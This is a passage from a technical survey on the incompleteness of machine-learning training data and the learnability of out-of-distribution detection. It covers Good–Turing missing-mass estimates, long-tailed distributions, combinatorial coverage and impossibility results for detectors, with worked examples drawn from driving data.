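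This calculation uses the $p_i$, which nobody knows for real roads. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way around that while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Take one drive out of the sample and check whether its kind also occurs among the other $n-1$ drives. It doesn't if, and only if, its kind occurred exactly once in the whole sample. So if $\Phi_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, a share $\Phi_1/n$ of the drives would have been a surprise given all the others, and this share is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. Its expected value is

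$$\frac{E[\Phi_1]}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} = E[M_{n-1}],$$

which is the expected missing mass after one draw fewer.

For example, if 2,000 types of scene occur only once in 100,000 drives, the estimated chance that the next drive contains an unseen type is 2,000/100,000, or 2%. About 3,700 of the 10,000 rare conditions would occur exactly once in 100,000 drives, so the estimate for them is the correct 3.7%.

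This estimate has to use class counts from before the data is cleaned, because removing rare classes can easily ruin it. Stallkamp and colleagues discarded every class with fewer than nine usable signs, so their published benchmark has no class that occurs only once, and its Good–Turing estimate is zero. Yet the team had filmed 27 more classes on the same roads.

The draws also have to be independent. A hundred drives down the same street in the same week are not independent draws from a year of driving. Kinds that would have been seen once are instead seen many times, so the estimate of how much remains unseen comes out too low.

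The estimate also depends on how inputs are divided into kinds. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method to continuous inputs by counting a new input as seen if it lies close enough to some sample point. The estimate is then the share of sample points with no other sample point that close. If "close enough" means identical in every pixel, practically every photograph is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If any two photographs containing a road count as close enough, the estimate for a set of road photographs is zero. A figure such as 2% is therefore meaningless without the list of kinds used to compute it. A sensible list groups inputs so that an example of a kind teaches the model something about the rest of that kind.

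### How far to trust the estimate

On average the Good–Turing estimate is slightly too high, since it describes a sample one draw smaller, but the excess is never more than $1/n$. Chance variation matters a good deal more. McAllester and Schapire proved in 2000 that, whatever the distribution, the error is very likely to be of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ at most. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, restate the result as

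$$\left|\frac{\Phi_1}{n} - M_n\right| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) \quad \text{with high probability.}$$

Later work supplied explicit constants for how far the missing mass can stray from its mean. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the bound as

$$\Pr\big(M_n \geq E[M_n] + \varepsilon\big) \leq e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

For 100,000 drives, the missing mass therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its expected value by more than 0.55 percentage points. An engineer has only the estimate $\Phi_1/n$, not the expected value, so the margin must also cover random error in the estimate. Replacing one drive changes $\Phi_1$ by at most 2, so by McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that $\Phi_1/n$ falls more than $\varepsilon$ below its mean is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/2}$. If each of the two bounds may fail with probability 2.5%, the margins are 0.61 points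 for the missing mass and 0.86 points for the estimate. Adding both to the 2% estimate gives 95% confidence that the true figure is below about 3.5%, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The typical error is much smaller than that margin. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimator's expected squared error under the least favourable distribution is between $0.608/n$ and $0.618/n$. For 100,000 drives, the square root of this is about 0.25 percentage points. The paper also proves that no estimator can guarantee an expected squared error below $0.25/n$, which has a square root of about 0.16 points for the same number of drives, so a better estimator could reduce the error only slightly.

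Lee and Böhme looked for some of that gain. They show that the Good–Turing estimate is the first term of an exact series,

$$E[M_n] = \frac{E[\Phi_1]}{\binom{n}{1}} - \frac{E[\Phi_2]}{\binom{n}{2}} + \frac{E[\Phi_3]}{\binom{n}{3}} - \cdots$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the number of kinds seen exactly $k$ times, and the remainder after $n$ terms shrinks exponentially with $n$. Using the whole series removes nearly all the bias. But the bias was small already. If 1,000 scene types occurred twice in the 100,000 drives, the second term would change the estimate by 0.00002 percentage points. Random scatter dominates the error, and Lee and Böhme found that their nearly unbiased estimator had about the same mean squared error as Good–Turing.

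They then rewrote the expected value in many equivalent ways, each suggesting a different estimator, and used a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly mutates candidates and keeps the best) to look for the one with the least error on the available sample. The resulting estimators had roughly 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, so their typical error was about a tenth lower. The main comparison used 200 classes and 100 to 400 draws. On the most skewed of the six distributions, with 100 draws, their average error was slightly higher than Good–Turing's. This case matters because road data probably also have a skewed distribution and too few draws.

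All these results concern the total probability of unseen events. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* points out that they don't extend to any single unseen event. A missing mass of 2% might consist entirely of unusual shop fronts or include a child on a sledge.

### Long tails

In the example with 10,000 equally rare conditions, a million drives would leave, on average, fewer than one condition unseen, because none is rarer than 1 in 100,000. If there are always rarer conditions, coverage improves much more slowly as data is added.

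Suppose the $i$-th most common kind has probability $p_i = c/i^2$, a power law with exponent 2, where $c = 6/\pi^2 \approx 0.61$ makes the probabilities add up to one. After $n$ draws, kinds with probability well above $1/n$ have almost certainly turned up, and kinds well below it mostly haven't. The dividing line is where $c/i^2 = 1/n$, at rank $\sqrt{cn}$, which is 78 for 10,000 draws. The kinds beyond rank $K$ have a total probability of about $c/K$, so those beyond the dividing line have about $\sqrt{c/n}$. Replacing the sum for $E[M_n]$ with an integral changes only the constant:

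$$E[M_n] \approx \int_0^\infty \frac{c}{x^2}\, e^{-nc/x^2}\,dx = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\pi c}{n}} \approx \frac{0.69}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A hundred times the data reduces the missing mass only tenfold.

| Number of draws | Missing mass, 10,000 conditions of probability 1 in 100,000 | Missing mass, power law with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | 3.7% | 0.22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.07% |
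| 10,000,000 | effectively zero | 0.02% |

The power law leaves much less missing mass than the other distribution when the sample is small, because a few common kinds make up most of its probability, but much more when the sample is large. For a general exponent $s > 1$, the missing mass falls as $n^{-(1-1/s)}$. With $s = 1.5$, a hundred times the data reduces it by a factor of only 4.6.

When the missing mass is tiny, an estimate that is off by a quarter of a percentage point is useless, so the error must be small relative to the mass itself. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator achieves a vanishing relative error for every distribution, so estimation requires some assumption about the tail. Power-law tails are a favourable case. For a class of distributions with such tails, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*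 (2018) shows that the Good–Turing estimator converges about as fast as any estimator can.

### Kinds seen only once

A kind that appears once in training no longer counts towards the missing mass, but a model may have learned very little about it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) studies how a learner should treat such a kind. It starts from the idea that image data have long tails within classes as well as between them. Pictures of birds, for example, vary by species, viewpoint and surroundings, and some of these subpopulations are much rarer than others. The SUN object-detection dataset has long tails both in the number of examples per class and in the ways buses and people are partly hidden. This is decent evidence for long tails in photographs, but the exponent for roads remains uncertain.

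Consider a subpopulation with a single training example. It may be "atypical", with a frequency of around $1/n$, in which case learning its label will help on future examples. Or it may be an "outlier", so rare that it will practically never return. One example cannot show which. A learner that ignores all such examples loses the atypical ones too, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels of both, even though many of them will never be useful. Feldman's theorem gives the price of not doing so:

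$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons mislabelled},$$

where a singleton is an example whose subpopulation occurs once in the training data, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it occurred exactly once.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are singletons, the only examples from their subpopulations, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%. By the Good–Turing estimate, the share of future inputs from unseen subpopulations is close to the share of singletons, so it is also about 17%. In this model the learner can only guess at those inputs, and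 a guess among ten classes is wrong nine times in ten.

The theory also predicts that restricting memorisation should reduce accuracy, and there is some evidence for this. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence a model. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers.

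The theory's weak point is its assumption that a learner knows nothing about a subpopulation until it has seen an example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts the theory but finds it unclear how well it applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. If so, a model that has seen a rare sign once and snow often may recognise that sign in snow.

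### Combinations

If a driving scene is described by 12 factors, such as weather, light, road type and traffic, and each factor has five possible values, there are $5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625$ possible combinations. Even if each drive covered a different combination, 100,000 drives would cover about 0.04% of them.

Testers of ordinary software have had this problem for decades, and many of them settle for covering every combination of a few factors at a time. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the count. With $k$ factors of $v$ values each, the number of $t$-way combinations of values is $\binom{k}{t}v^t$. For the driving scene this gives:

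| Factors taken together | Combinations of values |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,650 |
| 3 | 27,500 |
| 4 | 309,375 |
| 6 | 14,437,500 |
| 12 | 244,140,625 |

Each scene contains 66 of the 1,650 pairs of values, one for every pair of factors. If all values were equally likely and independent, 200 random scenes would miss only half a pair on average. Real weather doesn't meet those assumptions, and some pairs will be very rare. But a team can deliberately film 1,650 known pairs, which it can't do for 244 million conditions.

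The case for stopping at small combinations of factors rests on records of past failures. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, reports that in 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States, a single factor caused 65% of the software faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. Across browsers, servers, databases and other software, he found no failure that needed more than six factors. He lists whether this also holds for autonomous systems as an open question. One of his examples, a camera's failure to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, needed only two factors, but there is no obvious reason to expect neural network failures in general to involve as few factors as medical device failures.

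Even pairwise coverage often proves incomplete when measured. Kuhn and colleagues describe a set of nearly 7,500 NASA spacecraft tests that engineers had written by judgement, which still missed some pairs. Tests that engineers wrote by hand for the train maker Bombardier covered an average of 78.6% of pairs, 57% of three-way combinations and 13% of six-way combinations.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to machine learning. They compare two datasets by the share of value combinations in one that never occur in the other. Kuhn illustrates the measure with satellite images, some of which contain an aeroplane. The images, 21,151 from southern California and 10,849 from northern California, were described by 12 features with three values each. A model trained on the southern set did worse when applied to the north, but a model trained on the northern set did not do worse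 in the south. The northern set, though smaller, covered the other region better. It lacked only 2% of the pairs of values that occurred in the south, while the southern set lacked 12% of those in the north. This is a single pair of datasets, and Kuhn says much more work is needed on how such differences relate to accuracy.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested that relation on handwritten digits in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a network on upright digits and then showed it rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map made by another network, which compresses images to a few numbers. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its factor values occurred in the training data.

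| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

The network misread more of the uncovered images than the covered ones at every angle, so coverage did track difficulty. But it still read 81% of the uncovered images correctly at 15° and misread half of the covered images at 45°, so coverage alone does not determine whether the network reads an image correctly. None of the four factors measures rotation directly. When Cody and colleagues left out the map position, the only factor that rotation much affects, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared. They offer the results as a rebuttal to critics who say that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs, and the results do rebut that claim, provided someone has chosen the right factors.

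The list of possible combinations can be too short, but it can also be too long, because counting combinations that never occur makes a dataset look worse than it is. Kuhn and colleagues consider a small simulation that contains snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but no snow in sunshine. The missing combination counts as a hole unless one assumes that the data already contain every combination that matters. That assumption would be wrong here, since snow in sunshine is fairly common and the glare interferes with cameras.

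Unlike Good–Turing, a coverage table can show part of the structural gap. If the table lists "night" as a value and the team filmed only by day, every pair that includes night will be empty. But the table can contain only factors and values that somebody thought to list, and an engineer making one in 2010 would probably not have included rented electric scooters.

### Dimension and the convex hull

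People may summarise images using factors with five values, but the classifier receives numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Dividing each of $d$ dimensions into ten intervals produces $10^d$ cells. When $d = 6$, a million images could fill every cell if each fell in a different one. When $d = 12$, they could fill at most one cell in a million.

A model interpolates when it works out what lies between its training examples. "Between" usually means inside the convex hull of the examples, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, and call it extrapolation when a new point lies outside the hull. They argue that above about 100 dimensions a new point practically never lies inside,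 which would mean that a model can rarely fill the empty cells by interpolation.

A point is outside the hull if there is any direction in which it lies further out than every training point. On a line there are only two directions, and a new point rarely sets a record in either. In high dimensions there are enormously many directions that differ from one another, and nearly every new point sets a record in some of them. For points spread evenly through a ball, a theorem from 1988 by Bárány and Füredi puts the threshold at

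$$N \approx \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

As the dimension $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the convex hull of the $N$ training points if $N$ is above a threshold that depends on $d$, and outside it if $N$ is below. At $d = 100$, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

Balestriero and his co-authors found the same pattern in real images. They also tested the features that a network computes, where the data might be better organised. For ImageNet photographs and a trained ResNet-18, 90% of test images were inside the hull with 10 of the 512 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Across all the datasets and types of feature they tried, the share at 30 dimensions was between 0 and 22%.

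Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull of the training data is little indication of whether a model will be right, since models work well while extrapolating almost all the time. The hull is therefore a poor boundary for OOD detection, because a detector that rejected everything outside it would reject nearly every ordinary test image. Some engineers who use learned models inside optimisation problems restrict the optimiser to the hull, but *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) warns that this may be too conservative in high dimensions.

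Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the claim about extrapolation itself. Images have thousands of pixels, but they may vary in only a few underlying ways, such as the angle and size of an object. If training points lie along a curved wire, a new point between two of them on the wire is off the straight line that joins them, and so may be outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot found that he could compress the 128 features in the last layer of several networks to four to eight dimensions without losing accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images were inside the hull.

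Balestriero et al. had anticipated part of this. They show that a curve with one underlying dimension can still need exponentially many points if it bends through many dimensions, and that popular methods for plotting data in two dimensions make points look surrounded when none is. The second point is a weaker objection to Bonnasse-Gahot, who checked that his compressed features still supported the classification. *Over-parameterization* (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that image classification needs significant extrapolation even with 64 features, though its extent is limited.

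The two sides are mostly measuring in different spaces, so both can be right. Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding seems more useful here. Even in the compressed space, being inside the hull had no obvious relation to accuracy, but the network was more likely to classify a test image correctly the closer it was to the training examples. This relation was stronger in the better models. He tested only small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but if the pattern holds more widely, the exponential number of empty cells matters much less than the distance from a new input to the nearest training example.

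### What "always incomplete" means

Some training sets are complete for practical purposes. Suppose there are $K$ kinds of input and each has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ per draw. The probability that $n$ draws miss any of them is at most $K(1-p_{\min})^n$, so

$$n \geq \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \ln\frac{K}{\delta}$$

draws are enough to see every kind with probability at least $1-\delta$. A machine that sorts 200 types of screw in a closed factory, each making up at least one screw in 10,000, needs about 83,000 random screws for a 95% chance of having seen them all. For the 244 million driving conditions the same formula gives 5.4 billion drives, and that is on the generous assumption that all the conditions are equally likely. Sorting screws is a closed world in much the same way as Reiter's airline timetable, since the factory decides what goes into the machine.

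The claim that training data is "always incomplete" is literally true even for the screws, because the expected missing mass stays above zero after any finite number of draws, but that mass soon becomes too small to matter. The claim is substantial in two cases. First, if there are infinitely many kinds, any finite sample misses some, and if the tail is long, the missing mass falls slowly. Second, if the structural gap is above zero, the unseen probability never falls below that gap, however large the sample.

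Incompleteness does not imply that the model fails in either case. If its accuracy is $a$ on kinds it has seen and $b$ on kinds it has not, the unseen kinds reduce its overall accuracy by $U_n(a-b)$. With 2% unseen, and with $a$ = 96% and $b$ = 81% from Cody and colleagues' figures for slightly rotated digits, the loss is 0.3 percentage points. Even if the model got every unseen kind wrong, the loss would be under two points, although those errors might include the most dangerous ones.

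That reassurance depends on the 2%, which covers only the sampling gap. If all 100,000 drives took place by day and half of the driving in use happens at night, then at least half of the driving in use is in unseen conditions, but the Good–Turing estimate is still 2%.

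## Learning theory: when detection of unseen data is possible

If no training set will include every condition, engineers can fall back on a detector that recognises the missing ones, but they have to build it from the same incomplete data. Learning theory, the study of what an algorithm can infer from a sample, gives conditions under which such a detector can work and proves that some conditions are always needed.

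### The formal problem

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give the learner independent draws from an ID distribution, $D_{\text{in}}$, and nothing at all from the OOD distribution, $D_{\text{out}}$. They then test it on inputs from a mixture of the two,

$$D_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{in}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{out}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that an input is OOD. The learner has to produce a rule $h$, with $h(x)=1$ for "ID" and $h(x)=0$ for "OOD". A pair $(D_{\text{in}}, D_{\text{out}})$ is a domain, and a domain space $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of domains. The learner knows $\mathcal{D}$ but not which of its members it faces, so $\mathcal{D}$ contains every assumption about the world. For example, "new signs always differ from the known ones by at least this much" is a restriction on $\mathcal{D}$.

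The risk of a rule is its error rate on the mixture:

$$R(h) = (1-\alpha)\Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{in}}}\big(h(x)=0\big) + \alpha \Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{out}}}\big(h(x)=1\big).$$

A detector that rejects 5% of ID inputs and accepts 40% of OOD inputs has a risk of 0.085 when $\alpha = 0.1$, only slightly lower than the risk of 0.1 from accepting every input.

Detection is uniformly learnable in $\mathcal{D}$ if there is a sample size $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ that is enough for every domain in $\mathcal{D}$. With that many draws, the learner must achieve

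$$R(h) \leq \inf_{h'} R(h') + \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

The infimum is the lowest risk that any available rule could reach. Non-uniform learnability requires the same accuracy but lets the number of draws depend on the domain. The learner keeps drawing until it has enough, and need only stop eventually. A uniform guarantee would let a carmaker calculate how many images to collect before filming, rather than finding out during collection, as it would with a non-uniform one.

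### When ID and OOD inputs overlap

Suppose snow covers half of all familiar signs and half of all unfamiliar ones so thickly that nobody can tell them apart, and the rest are easy to distinguish. A detector has to accept or reject the snowy images. Accepting them adds $\alpha/2$ to the risk, and rejecting them adds $(1-\alpha)/2$. If $\alpha = 0.1$, accepting is better (0.05 against 0.45), and if $\alpha = 0.9$, rejecting is better by the same margin. The training data are identical in the two cases, so no learner can choose correctly in both.

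Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, turned this into a general result, extending a conference paper of 2022. They require low risk at every value of $\alpha$, because nobody knows in advance how common OOD inputs will be. They prove that learning is then possible only if, for every domain and every $\alpha$,

$$\inf_h R(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

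where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are the error rates on ID and OOD inputs. In the snow example the right-hand side is zero, since accepting everything makes the first term zero and rejecting everything makes the second term zero. The left-hand side is the smaller of $\alpha/2$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$. So the condition fails, and if $\mathcal{D}$ contains every possible domain, it fails for any set of rules worth considering.

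The result depends partly on $\alpha$ being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that if the learner knows $\alpha$, it can sometimes find the best rule despite an overlap, though that rule will still make mistakes on the snowy signs. They also show that when a perfect rule exists, knowing $\alpha$ doesn't affect whether detection is learnable.

### Disjoint supports are not enough

One might hope that the trouble ends when no input can come from both distributions. It doesn't, and a small example shows why.

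Suppose there are two million possible inputs. A random half are ID, the other half are OOD, and each input is equally likely within its half. The learner receives 10,000 ID samples, which cover about 9,950 distinct inputs after allowing for repeats. It has no way to tell the remaining ID inputs from OOD ones, so its best strategy is to reject everything it has not seen. This correctly rejects every OOD input but also rejects 99% of ID inputs. On an even mixture of ID and OOD inputs, the error is 49.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Reducing the error to 5% would take about 2.3 million samples, which is more than the total number of possible inputs.

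Now number the inputs from one to two million, and suppose the learner knows that the ID inputs are numbered consecutively. It can accept every input between the smallest and largest numbers in its sample. With 10,000 samples, it will miss about 100 ID inputs at each end, and the error falls to about 0.01%. The sample size is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the assumption.

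Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch theorem covers the first situation in general. They call a set of inputs "shattered" if, for every way of dividing it into an ID part and an OOD part, some domain in $\mathcal{D}$ divides it that way. If $\mathcal{D}$ shatters arbitrarily large sets, and also allows probability to move freely around within each support, then detection is not uniformly learnable. Whatever sample size the learner uses, some domain gives it an expected risk of at least

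$$\min\left\{\alpha,\ \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\right\},$$

or 25% on an even mixture. Their proof averages over all the divisions, as in the example above. It needs only $2N$ ID inputs and $N$ OOD inputs for a sample of size $N$, so the bound is lower than the 49.5% in the example, where unseen inputs are far more numerous.

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any ID distribution, some OOD distribution makes the detector no better than guessing. For example, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs is no better than guessing on an OOD distribution with 95% of its probability in the region the detector accepts. The supplement to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* has a similar result for tests that reduce an input to a single score. Except in degenerate cases, other distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training distribution, so a test that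 raises false alarms on 5% of ID inputs catches only 5% of inputs from those distributions. These results rule out a universal detector, but an OOD distribution built to match one detector's scores may contain only inputs that a camera would never record.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that even non-uniform learning is impossible for disjoint supports, a stronger result than the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a second domain, the ID distribution has a tiny hole somewhere in that interval, and the OOD distribution is a single point inside the hole. A sample of size $M$ misses a hole of width $w$ with probability $(1-w)^M$, so for any sample size, some holes are too small to notice. A learner that accepts most of the interval will probably accept the OOD point too, while one that rejects most of the interval will reject most ID inputs. No learner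 can keep its expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every such domain. A 90 speed-limit sign among familiar 80s and 100s may resemble a point in a small hole, so the construction may be less artificial than it looks.

Limiting the complexity of the rules doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable either. The usual measure of complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, with examples of every class, a finite VC dimension guarantees that learning is possible. Fang and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails for OOD detection with disjoint supports. Detection is not learnable in that setting if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, places no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and includes for each input at least one rule that rejects it. Most neural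 networks in common use meet these conditions if the inputs are continuous.

Fang and colleagues conjectured that a finite VC dimension would make OOD detection learnable if each domain had a single rule that did nearly as well as possible on both ID and OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a set of rules that each reject one point of an interval and accept the rest. The set has a VC dimension of 1, the smallest nontrivial value, and contains a correct rule for each domain. But the correct rule depends on where the OOD point is, which can't be determined from ID samples.

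### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can succeed. For fully connected neural networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, they assume disjoint supports and prove that a suitable network exists if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, can take $256^{3072}$ values, or about $10^{7398}$. But with a single known class, Fang and colleagues show that the set of rules must include almost every possible division of those inputs into ID and OOD, so the network would have to be far too large to be practical.

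Another of their conditions is that $\mathcal{D}$ contains finitely many ID distributions. If inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable if and only if a "compatibility" condition holds. For each ID distribution, one rule must be nearly optimal on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. This is stronger than the condition in the disproved conjecture, where the rule could change with the OOD distribution. Compatibility is sufficient because a learner with enough samples can identify which ID distribution they came from and use the rule for that distribution.

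Fang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that researchers only ever have finitely many datasets. This doesn't seem to justify it. If a carmaker has three datasets, more than three distributions could have produced them, and the carmaker has no list of those distributions. The theorem guarantees that an algorithm exists for a given list, but knowing that it exists isn't enough to write it.

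The third condition is easier to connect with practice. It assumes that an even mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere in a known region of finite size. OOD inputs then can't all be concentrated at a single point, and any part of the region that has no ID inputs must contain OOD ones. A learner can look for the smallest acceptable region that contains its samples, in effect treating the empty space as OOD. If the set of rules includes a perfect one and is not too complex, detection is learnable.

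Garov and Chaudhuri organise their results by what one assumes about the supports and densities. Inputs here are points in ordinary $n$-dimensional space.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| A gap of more than $\tau$ between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum diameter; otherwise not in general |
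| Disjoint supports and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | The same |
| Disjoint supports and a convex ID support | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, a convex ID support and an ID density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum diameter |

With a known gap $\tau$, the learner can draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example and accept any input that falls inside one. It will never accept an OOD input, and it will reject fewer ID inputs as the balls fill the ID support. Fang and colleagues had already found that detection is learnable across such a gap if the input space is compact (closed and bounded), and that a detector based on the nearest training examples eventually succeeds. Garov and Chaudhuri remove the requirement that the space be bounded for non-uniform learning. Their learner can first find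 the scale of the data by drawing $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ samples, or about 148 if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. It measures the distance from the first sample to the farthest of the others, ignores everything beyond that distance, and then calculates how many more samples it needs.

That number can be enormous. If the ID support has diameter at most $R$, the proof covers it with at most $M = (2\sqrt{n}R/\tau)^n$ small cubes and uses

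$$N = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\varepsilon}$$

samples. For a support ten times as wide as the gap and an error of 1%, this is about 900,000 samples in two dimensions, 5 billion in four, and $5 \times 10^{21}$ in ten. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and only the cubes that contain data matter. If images really vary in a handful of underlying ways, as Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed features suggest, the practical requirement could be far smaller. But the theorem does not promise it.

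The smoothness assumption in the third row allows the supports to come arbitrarily close, so it covers some near-OOD detection. A density $f$ is Hölder continuous if

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \leq C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$$

for fixed constants $C$ and $\gamma$, which limits how abruptly it can change. If the OOD density is smooth and is zero at a training example, it can be at most $C r^\gamma$ at distance $r$. Small cells around the training examples therefore contain very little OOD probability, and the learner can accept them. If it is the ID density that is smooth, the learner accepts only the cells in which it has found many samples, because the ID density must fade out before the OOD support begins. The first method relies on distance and the second on density, which are also the bases of two families of practical detectors. In both cases the learner has to know $C$ and $\gamma$ beforehand.

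A convex support has no holes or dents, so everything inside the convex hull of the samples must be ID. On a line, a convex support is the unbroken run from earlier, which is uniformly learnable. In two dimensions, nearly all the ID probability can lie on the edge of a disc. The hull of any finite sample is then a polygon with its corners on the circle, and a new point on the circle almost never falls inside it. A detector that accepts only the hull would therefore reject nearly all ID inputs, however large the sample. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this out, because the edge then has zero probability and the hull eventually covers almost all the ID probability. But the probability can still concentrate in a very thin ring. Thinner rings require more samples, so no single sample size works for every such distribution.

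### Learning from positive examples only

One can also assume that the ID region has a known type of shape, instead of restricting the distributions. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study a learner that must classify points inside and outside an unknown region after seeing examples only from inside it. They note that OOD detection with one known class is a problem of this kind.

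The cautious approach is to accept an input only if it lies in every allowed region that contains the whole sample. If the allowed regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, this means accepting the smallest box around the sample, which works. If they are half-planes, it means accepting the sample's convex hull, which has the same problem as the disc. An older theorem gives the exact condition: the regions formed by intersecting finitely many allowed regions must have a finite VC dimension. Boxes meet this condition because their intersections are also boxes. Half-planes are easy to learn from examples of both sides, but they fail the condition because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides.

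In that theorem, the learner can return a region of any shape. Ben-David and colleagues settle the case where it must return one of the allowed regions, much as a detector with a fixed architecture can draw only certain boundaries. Suppose the allowed regions are $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and every set $\{1,2,i\}$ with $i \geq 3$, and the sample contains only 1s and 2s, with many of each. The cautious answer, $\{1,2\}$, is not allowed. The learner can instead return $\{1,2,i\}$ with $i$ chosen at random from a long list. It will probably accept one number wrongly, but that number is unlikely to be any particular one.

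They prove that, in general, learning is possible if and only if the allowed regions have a finite VC dimension and the learner can always spread its false acceptances thinly in this way. Some families of regions can be learned only by a learner that chooses at random. For some families of VC dimension 1, even a non-uniform guarantee is impossible. This result agrees with the counterexample to Fang and colleagues' conjecture, although the two settings differ.

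### Why a perfect density model is not enough

The learners discussed so far have access only to a sample from the training distribution. If a learner had the exact training density, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, it seems that it could label an input $x$ OOD whenever $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is low, as in the definition that Tao and colleagues use.

But where the two distributions overlap, the probability that an input is OOD depends on $\alpha$ and on the ratio of the OOD density, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, to the training density, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, as in the formula given earlier with the definitions of OOD. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$. An input with $p_{\text{in}} = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.0001$ has a low training density but only about a 0.1% chance of being OOD. An input with $p_{\text{in}} = 0.3$ and $p_{\text{out}} = 3$ has a training density 30 times higher, but a 53% chance of being OOD.

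Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show how badly the low-density rule can fail. Let the training data come from $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data from $N(0,\varepsilon^2)$ with a small $\varepsilon$. The expected log density under the training distribution is

$$E[\log p_{\text{in}}(X)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{for ID data,} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 & \text{for OOD data.} \end{cases}$$

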